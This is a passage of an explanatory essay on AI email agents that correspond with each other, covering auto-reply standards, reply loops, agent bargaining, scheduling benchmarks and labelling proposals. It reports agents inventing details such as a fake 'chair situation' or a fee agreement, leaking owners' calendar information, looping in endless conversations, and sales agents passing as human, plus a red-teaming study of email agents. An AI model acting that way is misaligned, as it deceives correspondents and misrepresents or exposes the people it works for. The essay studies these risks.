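- A program shouldn't send the same absence notice to the same person more than once in several days. Moore suggests seven days as the default.
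- An automatic reply should normally have only one recipient.

The first two rules work only if both programs follow them, since one has to add the mark and the other has to act on it. The seven-day limit works even if the other program follows none of the rules, because a program that has sent its notice won't send another for seven days.

Inbox agents can bypass all of this without anyone intending it. An agent sends from the consultant's ordinary account, so unless its maker adds the Auto-Submitted line, the client's program has no technical sign that a machine wrote the message. Moore also says the line shouldn't appear on mail that a person submits manually. A draft the consultant approves by clicking Send arguably counts as manually submitted, while a reply sent under standing permission doesn't, so the agent's maker would have to treat the two differently.

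The seven-day limit doesn't fit agents either, because it covers repeated copies of an absence notice, and an agent writes a new reply each time. An agent that answered a client only once a week would also be useless.

### How fast a loop grows

If two agents each reply one minute after receiving a message, together they send one message a minute, or 1,440 a day. That would overwhelm both inboxes, though the rate would stay constant.

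With more agents and "reply all", it doesn't. Suppose the consultant writes to three people, all four of them have agents, and each agent replies to everyone for every message it receives. Her message produces three replies. Each reply reaches three agents, which makes nine replies in the second round, then 27, 81 and 243 in the fifth. In general, *n* agents produce

replies in round *k* = (n − 1)ᵏ

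If each round took one minute, the agents would send 59,049 replies in the tenth minute, although the mail provider's sending limits would presumably stop them before then.

Moore's rule of one recipient per reply prevents the growth but not the loop. If every agent replied only to the sender, the consultant's agent would be in three separate loops, with 4,320 messages a day in total.

A safer limit is for each agent to count its own automatic replies in a thread and stop after, say, five until its owner has looked at the thread. The four agents could then send at most 20 replies in total. This limit doesn't depend on labels or on the messages' content, and an agent that has it will stop even if the others don't have one.

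### Conversations that don't end

Unlike an out-of-office program, a language model can often recognise that a conversation is over, but it may keep replying anyway. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by Claude under the name Claudius. In the project's second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius a chief executive, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model. The two agents discussed business in their own Slack channel.

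Staff sometimes came in to find that the agents had been chatting all night and had drifted from sales to "eternal transcendence". One of Cash's messages mentions a period of 12 hours and 47 minutes, though that number may be as unreliable as the rest of the message. Anthropic eventually solved the problem with firmer instructions.

In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, an Anthropic researcher says that models left to discuss a topic reach a natural stopping point, start expressing gratitude, and then drift into a kind of bliss. He thinks training gives the models a slight tendency towards warmth, which builds up when each reply feeds the next. Prompts can steer them away from this. Two inbox agents could get stuck in a loop at the gratitude stage, replying "Thank you!" and "You're very welcome!" to each other.

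*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied a setting closer to real email. For two weeks, 20 researchers tested and tried to break a group of OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts. The agents answered routine messages themselves and were supposed to pass suspicious ones to their owners. One of the 11 case studies concerns agents that wasted resources by looping. But the agents talked to each other mainly on Discord, a chat service, so the case doesn't show how often agents would loop by email.

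Agents would do less damage if they replied less often. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. Two agents that answered mail only during these checks could exchange at most 96 messages a day. Shapira and colleagues found that the scheduled checks often failed, and that the agents tended to ask their owners for instructions even when told to act on their own.

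Some agents have endless loops in their own code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them (0.7%). One agent kept asking its model for a plan until it got one it could use. A search like this would probably miss a mail loop, because both agents can finish each reply correctly while each reply triggers another.

### Bargaining for their owners

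Exchanges between agents can end in a deal. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend using agents this way without human approval.

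The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large because the median price was only $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

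Participants rated the fairness of the deals almost identically for the two models, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is less conclusive than the evidence on prices. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which is too small a sample to show whether there was a real preference. The owner of the bike would still find it hard to notice her loss, because in an ordinary market she would see only the $38.

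Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale. If that holds elsewhere, the consultant can't make up for a weaker model by writing a tougher prompt. But the participants were colleagues trading spare belongings with money from their employer, and a company negotiating a yearly contract might set up its agent very differently.

### First offers and text that models like

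Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Agents for the customers searched for a restaurant or contractor, asked questions and paid, and agents for the businesses answered and made offers. All the people and businesses were invented, so the researchers could calculate how well each customer did:

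benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal normally costs $20, a customer who gets the right one for $18 gains $40 − $18 = $22. A customer who pays $15 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating she wanted loses $15.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they were given the three best matches. When an ordinary search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

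The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Some never waited for a second offer. In one test, even GPT-4.1, which compared offers the most, took the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

If this carries over to email, a client's agent that asks three consultants for quotes might hire whoever answers first. A consultant whose agent replies within a minute would beat a better one who reads her mail after lunch. The client can prevent this with a rule in ordinary code that keeps his agent from accepting any quote before Friday.

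Models may also prefer the way other models write. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave language models pairs of texts about the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would choose. They showed each pair in both orders, because some models favour whatever comes first. For texts by GPT-4, the results were:

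| Item described | Models chose the AI's text | People chose the AI's text |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific paper | 78% | 61% |
| Film | 70% | 58% |

If the AI's texts were better, people should have chosen them about as often as the models did. However, only 13 people took part, and the gap disappeared for film summaries by the older GPT-3.5. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, questioned whether the models were reacting to AI authorship itself, since nothing in the texts identified the author. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, pointed out that professionals had probably written many of the human texts, which makes poor human writing a less likely explanation.

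The consultant wouldn't need to find out which model her client uses, because the models all tend to prefer model-written text and the same text will suit most of them. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed 21,828 of the choices to see whether models favour their own text over other models' text. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so models may not favour their own text at all.

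This might lead an agent sorting an inbox to rank a polished sales pitch above a client's hurried note. But the experiment compared two descriptions of the same thing, while messages in an inbox differ in content, which probably matters more than style. The models it tested are also several generations old.

### Arranging meetings

Scheduling is the everyday email task that appears most often in this research. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had five agents use chat to arrange five meetings, one after another, with three agents in each. Every agent saw only its own calendar. A meeting counted as arranged if all three agents entered it for the same time and no earlier meeting was left inconsistent across calendars.

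Agents successfully scheduled 77% to 93% of their meetings, depending on the model and the version of the task, and needed three to four messages for each. In the simpler version, where every appointment was equally hard to move, each agent moved 0.18 to 0.44 more appointments per game than the best possible schedule required.

The agents gave away information about their owners' calendars as they talked. Zou and colleagues measured this by how far each agent's guesses about whether a slot in another's calendar was taken moved from 50% towards the truth. DeepSeek V4 Pro wasted the fewest moves in the simpler version but also revealed the most. Llama 4 Maverick revealed less than a third as much and arranged fewer meetings. An agent that doesn't say how inconvenient a slot is protects its owner's privacy, but the other agents can't avoid that slot for her sake.

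No published study seems to have tested two people's agents corresponding mainly by email. The experiments so far used other channels:

| Study | Where the agents wrote | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Slack | A real shop |
| Project Deal | Slack | Employees' real belongings |
| Agents of Chaos | Mainly Discord, some email | Test accounts |
| Magentic Marketplace | A simulated market | Invented orders |
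| CalBench | Simulated chat | Invented calendars |

Email differs from these experiments in ways that could change the results. Replies may take days, so an agent has more time to accept the first offer before others arrive. Threads get forwarded and copied to people who weren't there at the start, and no organiser ends the exchange. Models' tendencies, such as accepting first offers or sounding ever warmer, seem more likely to carry over to email than the exact rates.

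### What the two people gain and lose

The benefit is clearest with dates and simple facts. *PiSAs* (2026), a set of privacy tests, includes an exchange in which a coordinating agent asks whether Avi can attend a meeting on Wednesday at three. A single reply, which begins "I'm an AI assistant responding on behalf of Avi", confirms that he is free. The coordinator had also asked for any "constraints, preferences, or other context", and a more talkative agent could have responded with Avi's schedule for the whole week.

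When the consultant's client asks to move Thursday's meeting, their agents could agree on a new day while both people are doing other things. Each agent can check its own owner's calendar, so neither can book a time when the other's owner is already busy. But if one person's teaching hours are on a calendar their agent doesn't read, neither agent can account for them.

The client is normally a second reviewer of what the consultant sends. Suppose the consultant misses two thirds of the errors in her drafts, as the physicians did in Biro's experiment, and the client independently misses two thirds of those that reach him. Then 4/9 of the errors, or about 44%, get past both. If neither of them reads the exchange, only the client's agent can catch the errors.

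An agent may not notice an invented detail. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog wrote that life had been busy because it was moving into a new place, where it had a "chair situation". Anthropic suspects it was imitating a person online. The invention did no harm, and the day out went ahead. But a consultant's agent could write "as we agreed in March, the fee includes two revisions" when the consultant and client had agreed no such thing. If the client's agent replies "Yes, that's right", both sides will seem to have confirmed the agreement, and either agent may later use the thread as a source.

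A second agent is also a poor reviewer if it has the same weaknesses as the first. Cash was meant to stop Claudius from being too generous. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, both agents were ready to go ahead, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Two agents that represent different people may also run on the same model without either owner knowing.

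The owners may still be bound by what their agents agree to. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which allows the parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Anthropic writes that the legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf don't exist yet, which is too strong for the United States. The law is less clear about what happens when an agent made up one of the terms.

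When one agent drafts an email and another summarises it, the recipient may not see everything the sender said. Suppose a consultant types "Tuesday's fine if he's signed by then". Her agent turns this into three courteous paragraphs, and the client's agent summarises them as "She can do Tuesday", leaving out the condition. If drafting and summarising each keep such a condition 95% of the time, it will be lost in about one case in ten (1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10). Both people have the full email, but neither has a reason to open it until the client turns up on Tuesday without having signed. Her original sentence would have been quicker to read and harder to misunderstand.

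### Labels and structured messages

The simplest proposal is to label mail from agents. The internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton has argued for one universal mark on machine-generated replies. He suggests extending the Auto-Submitted line with types such as "error" or "warning", and an "agent" type could be added the same way. Moore allowed for new values if the body that sets internet standards approves them, though he doubted anyone would need them.

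A label would let the client's agent recognise a machine and count its replies, or ask the client before agreeing to anything. The client could also decide to telephone instead. But under the existing rules, programs shouldn't answer marked mail at all. If all agents followed them, the mark would stop useful exchanges as well as loops, and the consultant's agent and the client's couldn't settle on a day.

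An older draft submitted to the IETF, the standards body, avoided this with an "inter-application" value for automatic answers to automatic mail. The value was followed by a number that went up with each reply, so the recipient's program could stop the exchange when the number got too high. Moore's standard has no such counter. Reviving it would let two agents exchange four or five messages to find a date, then leave the rest to their owners.

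Labels work only if senders use them, and many have reasons not to. People tend to find a sender less sincere when they know that AI wrote the message, and a sales agent gets more replies if it passes for a person. Spammers won't label anything. A missing label therefore wouldn't show that a person wrote the message, and the client's agent would need its own reply limit anyway. Senders have more reason to use labels that prevent loops between honest agents, because nobody wants those loops. A mark in the header is enough for this purpose, since only the programs have to see it.

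A more ambitious proposal is for agents to exchange structured messages instead of ordinary prose. Bansal and colleagues list several standards for messages between agents, including Google's Agent2Agent and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol. Google's payment protocol adds signed "mandates" for purchases that agents make. A structured offer has separate fields for the item, quantity and price, so code can check whether the price is within the consultant's limit. The exchange can also have a definite end. In a scheduling test in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), each agent puts a hold on a time, and the program books the meeting when the two holds match. If the holds never match, the run ends after a fixed number of messages.

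The way an exchange is structured can also limit what agents reveal. Zou and colleagues describe one method in which every participant tells the organiser how inconvenient each slot would be, and the organiser picks the least inconvenient one for the group. This finds good times but reveals a lot about everyone's week. In another method, participants exchange only proposals and replies, which keeps more information private but may move important appointments.

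Fields can still contain false information, however, such as "Tuesday, 10:00" when the consultant is teaching then. Structure doesn't remove the models' habits either, since the agents in Microsoft's market sent their offers in fixed fields and still took the first one. Both sides also have to support the same system, whereas email reaches anyone with an address, including people without an agent.

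Calendar invitations sent by email already give a date and time that both software and people can read, and a person can accept them. If a consultant's agent and her client's agent settled meetings by sending invitations instead of paragraphs, there would be little text to expand or summarise, and the client could quickly see the whole agreement. That wouldn't work for a complaint or a negotiation over fees, where the consultant and her client would probably want to read each other's words.
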